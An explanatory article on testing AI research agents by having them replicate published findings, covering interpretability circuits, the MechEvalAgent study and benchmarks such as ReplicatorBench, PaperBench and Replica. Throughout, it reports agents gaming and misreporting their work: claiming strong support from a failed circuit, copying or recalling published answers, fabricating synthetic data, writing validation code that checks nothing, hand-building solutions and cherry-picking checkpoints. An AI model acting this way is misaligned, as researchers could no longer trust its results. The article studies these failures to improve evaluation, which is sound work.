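# Testing AI research agents by having them replicate published findings

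## What a replication task is and what it tests

A replication task is a test for AI systems that do research. The tester picks a finding from a published paper, gives the system the paper's goal and hypothesis, and leaves it to plan and run experiments that test the hypothesis. Researchers use such tasks to learn whether the system carries out the experiment its instructions describe, and whether it bases its conclusion on its own results or on what it remembers or expects.

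One such task concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The agent being tested must find the parts of the network that produce this prediction. Researchers published an answer in 2022, and the agent starts with their hypothesis that a small group of components detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other name to the output.

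The system being tested is a research agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps to carry out a study. The agent's written instructions are called the brief. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) sets ten replication tasks, including this one. Each brief gives the goal, the hypothesis, the model and data, some methods the agent may use, the constraints, and the files it must produce.

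The agent submits a research record consisting of a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough that explains how to run the code, and a report. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal whether the agent, without saying so, replaced the intended method with one that gave more favourable results. The walkthrough shows whether someone else could repeat the work. The report links claims to evidence, and anyone with the code can test those links. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier account of the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argued for a fixed format because some agents write paper-style reports while others leave scattered scripts, which makes judgements depend more on presentation. They also wanted the record to include the agent's detours, which show whether it revises a hypothesis when the results go against it.

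The evaluator is whoever judges the record. It can be a person or another AI agent.

### The "John and Mary" circuit

The example belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head gives each available token a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. At the final "to", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and so add mostly information about that name. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

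Researchers measure the behaviour with logits, the scores that the model assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*^*d* times as probable as "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 sentences of this type and found that the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or a ratio of about 35 to 1. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence.

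Finding the components responsible requires intervening on the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one component's output with its output on a different sentence, such as one with three unrelated names. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component was carrying information that the prediction depended on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced influences backwards from the output using a refinement called path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

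They arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the explanatory work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They put most of their weight on the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") act at the final "to". They pick up this signal and steer the next group away from "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the final "to". They put their weight on the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

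Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, help detect the repetition in another way. Negative name mover heads lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, possibly to hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled. The researchers discovered them when they disabled all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

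To test a proposed circuit *C*, they knocked out the attention heads outside it, replacing each output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Write *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference that remains, and *F*(*M*) for that of the whole model. For the 26-head circuit,

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46,

which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

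Wang, Variengien and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their account. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently, they found a discrepancy of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's whole score. They did not work out what the MLP layers, the network's other main components, contribute. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full model's score as the 26-head version did. An agent could therefore have good evidence for a somewhat different list of heads, so counting matches with the published list would be a poor way to grade it.

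### Rerunning, replicating and rediscovering

Replication tasks test different skills depending on the materials they give the agent. The tasks that provide the most help include the original code and data, and the agent has to get the code running. Agents now do this very well. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested them on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a set of such tasks from several disciplines. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four each scored 97.4%. A high score shows that an agent can repair software environments and extract the right number, but not that it can design an experiment.

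An agent that isn't given the original code has to write its own. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers and a description of the methods, but withheld the code, the results and the papers themselves. The three agents that did best at matching the signs of the original coefficients did so for 85–91% of the coefficients they recomputed. Kohler and colleagues call this reproduction, because the data are the same, and keep "replication" for similar methods applied to new data. Bai and colleagues instead use "replication" for tasks in which the agent starts from a stated hypothesis, draws up its own plan and writes new code to test it. The brief may suggest methods, but the agent can use others.

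The replication tasks that give the agent the least information supply only a question. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its tasks on a paper about how language models use long inputs. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in the text. The benchmark withholds the experimental design and the finding, which is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. The score combines the proportion of claims in the agent's conclusion that match the paper's with the proportion of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100, though the agents used models of the GPT-5 generation, which newer models have since overtaken.

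Rediscovery requires more judgement from an agent about what to test. It also makes instruction following (whether the agent pursued the goal, hypothesis, method and constraints in the brief) harder to assess, because the brief prescribes so little that an unexpected experiment may be a sensible choice. A replication task fixes the hypothesis in advance, so an evaluator can see whether the agent tested it.

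### The University of Chicago study

Bai and colleagues assembled 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were agents' replications of published findings, including the "John and Mary" circuit, how a model picks a year later than a given one, and how a small network does modular addition. Another ten came from open-ended questions with no established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm, so the agent had to form its own hypothesis. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had written for their own projects. These often lacked a plan, so the team extracted goals, claims and methods from the accompanying papers. It skipped the checks on instruction following because nobody had written a brief.

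The team chose interpretability deliberately. In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, team member Chenhao Tan called it a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and a researcher can test many of the claims directly by intervening on the network. Tan thought the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

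The team built its research agent on Scribe, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Scribe gives a coding agent a live notebook where it can run code piece by piece while keeping a loaded model in memory. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* explains that the notebook also keeps code, results and commentary in one file. This is convenient for the agent and lets an evaluator trace what it did.

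The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divides the work among specialised agents that examine coherence (whether plan, code, results and conclusions agree with one another and with the brief), reproducibility (whether the code works and a fresh run gives the same results), and generalisability (whether the finding carries over to new models or data). Each agent answers pass-or-fail checklist items. Item CS4, for example, requires an explicit justification for the key design choices and conclusions. The team ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Three authors also judged the outputs by hand with the same checklist, one person to each output.

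Bai, Holtzman and Tan give two reasons for including replications. First, replications resemble ordinary delegation, in which a researcher hands over a well-defined experiment and expects it to be carried out as specified. Second, replications carry a risk of what they call hallucinated reasoning, in which the agent presents a conclusion as the result of an experiment that does not support it. The agent may recall the published finding from its training data and repeat it regardless of what its own experiment shows. They thought this risk was especially high for the "John and Mary" task because models may have seen similar circuits in training.

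### Right answers without evidence

A published answer makes an agent's report much easier to judge. If an agent reports how a model represents sarcasm, the evaluator has no settled result to compare it with, whereas a report on the "John and Mary" circuit can be checked against 26 named heads and a score of 87%. But because the brief states the hypothesis, an agent could match the paper's conclusion without running anything, just by writing that the hypothesis holds. Agreement with the paper is therefore very weak evidence that the agent ran a proper experiment.

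Agents take shortcuts when they can. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues let agents see the published results, and the agents often copied them. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the original CORE-Bench that allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer already stored in a file instead of computing it. Even if the answer is removed from the files, the model may still remember it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the "John and Mary" circuit without running an experiment. They also object more generally to grading by final answer, because it ignores how the agent got there.

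A coding agent can run a test suite to learn that its code is wrong, but Goodfire notes that research agents have no comparable check on whether a result is correct. Its staff found that agents lean towards optimism in that situation. When a bug or failed download blocked them, some agents generated synthetic data to fill the gap.

An evaluator therefore has to ask about the instructions and the evidence separately, which gives four possible outcomes.

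| | Results support the conclusion | Results do not support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent followed the brief** | A sound test of the hypothesis | The right experiment with an unfounded conclusion |
| **Agent departed from the brief** | A sound answer to a different question | Neither the requested experiment nor evidence for the claim |

An agent can reach the published answer in any of the four cells, and a sound test can fail to produce it. Suppose an agent runs the specified experiment on GPT-2 small, finds that the circuit it proposed performs badly, and reports this. It has done the job, even though its conclusion disagrees with the paper. Grading by agreement would rank it below an agent that got the same bad result and announced success, as one did on this task in the Chicago study.

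An agent that departs from its brief can produce sound evidence and still defeat the purpose of the task. If GPT-2 small failed to load and the agent studied the larger GPT-2 medium instead, its report might be accurate. But in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that some of the heads directly affecting its output behaved in more complex ways than the name movers. The agent's results would therefore provide little evidence about the hypothesis it was supposed to test.

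Tan described a case from a "John and Mary" type task in which both things went wrong. To validate the components it had picked, the agent needed to intervene on the network and measure the effect. Its validation code only checked whether each component was on the list of source nodes it had to choose from, so any component on that list would have passed, whatever it did in the network.

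## Choosing a published finding to test against

A finding suits a replication task only if an experiment could contradict it. The claim "GPT-2 small understands dates" fails this condition because almost any result would fit. A more testable finding concerns how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model tends to continue with a number above 32. Haklay and colleagues summarise the published account, which attributes this behaviour to eight attention heads that pick out the starting year and four MLP layers that raise the probability of later years. An agent can use activation patching to replace the outputs of these twelve components with those from the same sentence starting in 1701. If the model still avoids numbers below 32, something outside the twelve components must be causing it to do so.

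The experiment also has to be quick and inexpensive, because agents' results vary from run to run and an evaluator has to repeat the work. Small networks such as GPT-2 small keep computing costs low, and a well-defined experiment takes less time to evaluate. In the Chicago study, human evaluators took an hour on average to judge a replication and 2.3 hours to judge an agent's answer to an open-ended question.

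The tester must also be able to trust the published answer, and famous findings often fall short here.

### The ten findings in the Chicago study

Bai and colleagues took their ten findings from work published between 2022 and 2024.

| Task | What the network does | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | The heads that find and copy the right name |
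| Greater-than | Completes "from 1732 to 17" with a later year | The components that compare the years |
| Acronyms | Turns "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO" | The components that predict several letters in a row |
| Gendered pronouns | Chooses "she" or "he" for a person in the sentence | The components that link pronoun and person |
| Copy suppression | Avoids repeating an earlier word | Heads that find earlier uses of a word and lower its score |
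| Induction | Predicts "B" after "A B … A" | Two kinds of head that work in sequence |
| Docstring | Names the next argument in a Python function's documentation | The circuit that retrieves the name |
| Modular addition | Computes (*a* + *b*) mod *p* | The mathematical method the network has learned |
| Balanced brackets | Decides whether every bracket in a sequence has a partner | A mechanism that works like a counter |
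| Max of K | Outputs the largest number in a list | The circuit that finds the maximum |

Most of these behaviours have a clear right answer for each input, so an agent can measure how much an intervention damages performance. The docstring network has only four layers and no MLPs, which leaves fewer places to search. Induction gives the agent a two-step mechanism to test. An early head records at the position of "B" that "A" came just before it. When "A" appears again, a later head attends to a position with that record and copies "B" from it. Disabling the early head should stop the later one from attending to the right position.

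Modular addition has an unusually precise published explanation. The task is addition on a clock with *p* hours, and the network represents each number as an angle. It can then add two numbers with trigonometric identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*. An agent can look for these waves inside the network, remove them and see whether the network still adds correctly.

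Bai and colleagues describe all ten tasks as having documented "ground-truth" circuits, but some of the sources are weaker than that phrase suggests. The pronoun circuit comes from a hackathon entry with "preliminary" in its title, and the docstring circuit comes from a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The bracket task comes from a training course that supplies a worked solution. Bai and colleagues also describe the induction task in two incompatible ways. In the appendix, the task is to explain why "B" becomes likely after "A B … A". In the task list, it is to explain why recently seen tokens become less likely, which is closer to copy suppression. An agent given the second description would test the wrong hypothesis.

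A well-known finding has established methods and plenty of documentation, but the agent may have memorised the answer. Researchers also often reuse the same few circuits. Three of the ten (indirect object, greater-than and acronyms) are among the behaviours that Haklay and colleagues use to test their own agent, so a flaw in one published circuit can distort several evaluations.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

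Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four of these circuits against three demanding standards:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do as well as the whole model. On each example, let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time, so |P(Δ > 0) − ½| should be close to zero.
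- **Independence.** Removing the circuit should remove the ability. The score of what remains should then reveal nothing about how the full model scores on the same example.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed to be useless, and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. A connection in the published circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

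The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the induction circuit passed independence and minimality. The tests are strict, and all four circuits still far outperformed random subnetworks. But the researchers could remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits in the study with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

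Shi and colleagues also tested two circuits that researchers had written directly into a network's weights, and both passed every test. The tester knows the right answer for certain when researchers have built the circuit themselves, and the agent can't have memorised the circuit if it is unpublished. But networks built by hand may be much tidier than networks that learn from data.

Labels for individual heads can be unreliable too. An earlier analysis of "John and Mary" sentences in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, labelled one head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues' agent did not find this pattern consistently. When the researchers ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text collection, the previous token received the most weight in only 42% of them. The head may behave more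 regularly on the sentences for which it got its label. Even so, an evaluator who graded by the label would penalise an agent for reporting what its experiments found.

They found a similar problem in LLaMA-7B, a larger model that can keep track of which object is in which box. The published account labels 40 of the model's attention heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the correct object and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, one of these heads put its highest attention weight on the correct object 90% of the time, and another did so 2% of the time.

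### Scoring groups of heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that doesn't depend on a published answer. Their agent describes what each head does, and a language model then groups the heads by function. If two heads do have the same function, replacing one's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output.

Each head has two sets of weights to swap. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which positions the head draws on, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it adds to the current position. The researchers swapped each set separately and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They defined the distance between two heads as

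dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it equals ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) over all possible tokens. The researchers measured these distances on 40 examples for each task.

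They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which is the average of its heads' silhouettes. A head's silhouette is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette approaches 1 when the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and is negative when the head is closer to another group.

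| Behaviour | Random groups | Experts' published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "John and Mary", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of listed objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groupings beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure detects something real. The agent's average score always falls between the two. Its best grouping beats the experts' on three tasks, but it was chosen from fifteen per task, so some of that advantage may be luck. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, the model with the disputed "previous-token" head, where the correlation was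 only 0.03.

A high score shows that the heads in a group are interchangeable, but the agent could still misdescribe their shared function. The measure also gives little evidence about whether the agent found the right heads. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### When the paper leaves the method open

A finding can be correct and still make a poor test if its paper does not specify exactly how the researchers reached it. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had this problem when they asked agents to reproduce a 2022 astronomy paper by Rix and colleagues. Rix and colleagues measured how far a population of old stars, poor in heavy elements, spreads around the centre of the Milky Way, and reported a figure of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

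Every run recovered the main qualitative result, that these stars cluster towards the centre, but the numbers did not match. The paper's selection rule produced nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The text was also ambiguous about which part of the sky to include and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements.

To test how much these ambiguities mattered, the team ran 12 analyses, covering every combination of three sample definitions, two sky regions and two treatments of the bias. It fixed all 12 in advance and did not use the published figure to choose among them. Only one gave about 2.70 kiloparsecs, the published value, and the results ranged from 2.16 (20% below it) to 3.53 (31% above it).

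The paper by Rix and colleagues gave a bias correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds for parallax, the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers use parallax to work out a star's distance. A star 8 kiloparsecs away, roughly the distance of the galactic centre, has a parallax of only 0.125 milliarcseconds, so the correction matters a great deal. The agents read the number but did not apply it to the later calculation until the twelve analyses had shown its effect. They missed a connection that the paper did not spell out, so a mismatch can come from both the agent and the paper.

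Wang, Qi and colleagues also examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and judged that eleven left unspecified at least one choice needed to reach the reported result. That proportion is less reliable than the twelve-way comparison, because some of the problems they list may come from text extraction errors or missing supplementary files, and another team might classify them differently. Their paper also leaves blanks where the names of the models and the number of runs should be.

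Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, found a similar limit with a different approach. They asked language models to reconstruct a method for estimating the spectra of objects beyond Neptune, giving them first the original paper's title, then its abstract as well, and finally the full methods section. They sorted the answers into clusters and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each cluster. Entropy is zero if every answer uses the same method and rises as the answers spread across more clusters. With more text, the models converged on the same overall algorithm but still implemented it in different ways. Lin and Sie acknowledge that some of that variation may come from the models themselves, and they studied only one method.

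A paper's qualitative claim is often the safest target. If the exact number matters, the tester can use the brief to settle any open choices, or run the reasonable alternatives in advance and accept any result within the range of their results.

### Findings that fail to replicate

The original researchers reported all ten findings in the Chicago study as true, so an agent that always confirmed the hypothesis would agree with every paper. A set of tasks needs some false hypotheses to expose this habit.

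*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) is such a set, drawn from the social and behavioural sciences. Its claims come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which human researchers tried to replicate published claims on new data. The first version had 19 claims. The current one has 39, of which 20 met the replicators' criteria for success and 19 did not. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, explains in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that agents must show they can recognise a result that does not hold.

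Nguyen and colleagues kept only claims that a single quantitative test could settle with a clear pass or fail. They also required observational data from online or archival sources, along with the human team's plan, data and code. The agent then works through three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent reads the original paper, records details of the claim, data and method, and searches the web for new data that could test the claim.
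2. **Generation.** The agent preregisters its study, meaning that it writes down its hypothesis, data and analysis before running anything. It then carries out the plan on new data that the benchmark supplies. In the easy setting it also gets the human replicators' code, and in the hard setting it has to write its own.
3. **Interpretation.** The agent compares its results with the original and with the preregistered criteria, then decides whether the claim passed. This usually requires a statistically significant effect (*p* < 0.05) in the same direction as the original.

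The benchmark scores 3,128 checkpoints. Each claim has 24 on the extracted information, 30 on the plan, 10 on execution, 13 on interpretation and one on the final verdict. The rest concern the search for data. A language model grades most of the checkpoints against documents from the human replication. The final verdict is simpler to grade because it is right only if it matches the human team's. An inconclusive answer counts as wrong.

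| Source of the verdicts | Correct in the first version (of 19) | Correct in the current version (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 (79%) | 30 (77%) |
| o3 | 11 (58%) | 26 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | 13 (68%) | 24 (62%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 (37%) | 19 (49%) |
| Answering "criteria met" every time | 14 (74%) | 20 (51%) |

The last row shows why the balance of successful and failed replications matters. In the first version, an agent that approved every claim without reading it would have beaten three of the four models. (This uses the paper's table, which lists 14 successful replications and 5 failures. A sentence elsewhere in the paper gives 4 and 15, but GPT-5's reported precision and recall fit a 14-to-5 split.) On the newer claims, the same strategy does little better than a coin toss. GPT-5's lead over it grows from one claim to ten, while GPT-4o is only four claims ahead. All four models are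 now well behind the best available, so the benchmark's design will stay useful for longer than these scores.

Good scores on the earlier stages did not guarantee a correct verdict. In the 19-claim version, o3 scored 98 out of 100 for its plans and 96 for execution, yet got only 11 verdicts right. Finding data was harder for every model. GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources for 12 of the 19 claims, and all of them for only 3.

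The scores for plans and interpretations depend heavily on the grader. GPT-4o gave o3's plans that average of 98, but GPT-5 gave them 54. On a sample of 128 checkpoints, GPT-4o's grades correlated with human evaluators' grades at 0.66, and GPT-5's at 0.53. The verdicts avoid this problem. But a human team's failure to replicate a claim on one new dataset doesn't prove that the claim is false, so an agent that disagrees with the team isn't always wrong.

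Some wrong verdicts came from code that ran without errors. In one case, an agent was translating an analysis from R into Python, and the program crashed because it had not loaded any data. The agent fixed the crash by loading "data_clean.rds", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct.rds". Both files existed, so the mistake caused no error message, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion.

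Access to the original code also affected the results. When GPT-5 had only the data and had to write the analysis itself, it explored the data more and produced more detailed plans, but its final verdicts agreed less often with those of the human researchers.

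## Deciding how much of the paper to show the agent

A paper contains a question, a method, results and usually a hypothesis, and its authors may have released their code. A tester can show or hide each of these separately. An agent that gets the method mainly has to carry it out, while an agent that gets only the question also has to design the experiment. An agent that sees the results knows what its experiment is supposed to show.

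*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between how easy a replication is to grade and how faithfully the task measures the ability to replicate. Existing benchmarks range from giving the agent nearly everything to asking it a single question.

### The paper without all of its code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers, including the results, and asked them to write code that reproduces the findings. The agents also got clarifications from the papers' authors and could browse the internet, but they could not use the authors' code or see the marking scheme. A monitor searched the logs for forbidden websites, and the team gave zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

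The marking scheme for each paper is a tree. The top node represents replicating the whole paper, and the nodes below divide this into smaller and smaller parts. The lowest nodes are pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. Each is a check on whether the code correctly implements part of the method, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. The score for each higher node is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

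Because the agent can read the method, a failed code requirement usually means the agent implemented something wrongly or not at all. If the code looks right and runs but the results don't match the published ones, the cause could be a subtler error or a problem with the paper.

In 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while researchers with machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of their three attempts.

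Most of the newer scores come from a cheaper version called Code-Dev, in which a judge reads the code but nobody runs it. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported Code-Dev scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparable score from 2025 is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, although Qwen used a different judge. Agents can now write most of the code that these papers call for, but Code-Dev doesn't test whether that code produces the published results. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full version.

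OpenAI created PaperBench and has tested its own models on ten of the benchmark's papers. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than any of its previous models. By March 2026, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking no longer listed PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement.

Showing the agent the results weakens the evidence from a match, because the agent can keep changing its code until the numbers agree. PaperBench runs the submitted code on a fresh machine, which helps expose numbers that the agent typed into a results file, but code tuned to hit the published value would still produce it.

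*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that gives the agent a paper without its numerical results, most of the paper's code, and the command that runs the experiment. One or more functions are missing from the code, and the agent must write them, run the command and report the numbers. It passes only if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces. The benchmark's 85 functions come from four papers and average 26 lines each.

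| Model | One function removed | Two functions removed | Two functions, if the chances were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most of the models passed almost nothing. The last column of the table squares the success rate for one missing function, which gives the chance of getting two right if the outcomes are independent. Most of the drop from one missing function to two is therefore expected, since the agent has to succeed twice. The actual rates are lower still, perhaps partly because tasks with two missing functions have more experiments to match (8.7 on average, compared with 6.1). Models have improved greatly since, but small errors still accumulate when an agent has to write more of the code.

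The paper's text also helped GPT-4o more as the team removed more functions from the code. When only one was missing, GPT-4o did fairly well without the paper, presumably because the surrounding code showed what the function had to do. Passing such a task is weak evidence that an agent understood the method.

A failure on AutoExperiment usually comes from a coding error, because the command already specifies the experiment. Agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs the agent recovered and produced working code, but only 18.6% ended with code that was also correct.

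### A paper with one figure missing

Falck and colleagues removed even less of the paper. In Replica, their benchmark, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to run an experiment to recreate the figure. The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a powerful AI chip. If the original experiment is too big for that, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can. The 310 tasks come from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026.

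The judge is another AI agent, which can inspect and run the code and also sees the original figure. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five things, then averages them:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its limited computing power
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

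The team used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that plans the research and delegates coding to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, the judge scored them, and the training algorithm made Faraday more likely to repeat the choices in the higher-scoring attempts.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. The 60% is the better guide to its general ability because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons. But the team had chosen cases in which the judge had scored Faraday much higher, so the result doesn't show how often people would prefer its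 work overall.

Blacking out the figure does not hide the expected result, because the rest of the paper still discusses it. One task concerns Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills by exploring a game. The missing figure shows whether those skills help with new tasks. In its best run, Claude wrote the library by hand and included skills that solved the target tasks, so the experiment no longer tested whether learned skills transfer.

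Another task requires a neural network to learn to produce regular pulses. When training failed, GPT-5.5 used favourable starting weights and extra training signals to steer the network towards the pulses, then picked a saved version that produced them. Faraday's coding assistant also tried to build the solution by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked.

The team had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback. The final prompt described the specific failures, but GPT-5.5 did not score meaningfully higher with it.

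The scoring also gives agents an incentive to agree with the paper. An agent that ran a sound experiment and found no effect could lose marks both for how its figure looks and for failing to support the claim. Faraday beat Claude on these two scores and on its use of computing power, but only matched it on integrity and on implementing the paper's experiment.

### The method without the results

Other testers withhold the paper and give the agent a description of what to do. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplies a research question, an outline of the method and the original paper's code without the scripts for the experiment the agent must replicate. It contains 461 tasks built from 51 machine-learning papers. A language model compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with the originals, and a separate check determines whether the code runs.

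In 2025 the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, got everything right in only 0.5% of the tasks that the team checked by running the code. Scored on each part separately, it averaged 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation and 21.0% for conclusions, but it averaged only 2.9% on a combined score for code that both suited the task and ran. This suggests that many of its correct conclusions did not come from a working experiment. An agent can still guess the results when they are withheld, especially if the question has only two plausible answers.

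In their social-science study, Kohler and colleagues gave the agents a much fuller account of the method. A language model extracted the research question, the data preparation and the specification of every regression from each paper. The agents also got copies of the paper's tables with every value blank. The team told the extraction model to leave out results and conclusions, and checked the table descriptions for stray numbers. A separate audit checked whether agents had typed statistics directly into their code instead of calculating them.

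Even the weakest of the seven agents matched the sign of 78% of the original coefficients, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, placed more than 80% of its coefficients within the original 95% confidence intervals. These figures leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about 18% of the total on average.

When the numbers didn't match, the largest group of errors came from the papers. One paper did not explain which codes in its data meant support for the Democrats. Claude Code assumed A1 and A2, while an agent using GPT-5.4 correctly chose A4 and A5 and got a better grade. Neither agent had disobeyed an instruction. A language model produced this breakdown of errors, so it is tentative, but it shows why a tester should look for gaps in the brief before blaming the agent.

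### A hypothesis, or only a question

The replication briefs in the Chicago study state the hypothesis but let the agent choose its method. On the "John and Mary" task, the agent tested its proposed circuit and found that it kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit on its own scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published work, but its conclusion could also be explained by the brief, which had stated the hypothesis.

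Leaving out the hypothesis does not prevent such overclaiming. In one of the study's open-ended tasks, the agent had to find out how a model recognises questions it can't answer. It claimed to have found an important circuit, although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The brief suggested no answer, but the agent formed its own hypothesis and stuck with it.

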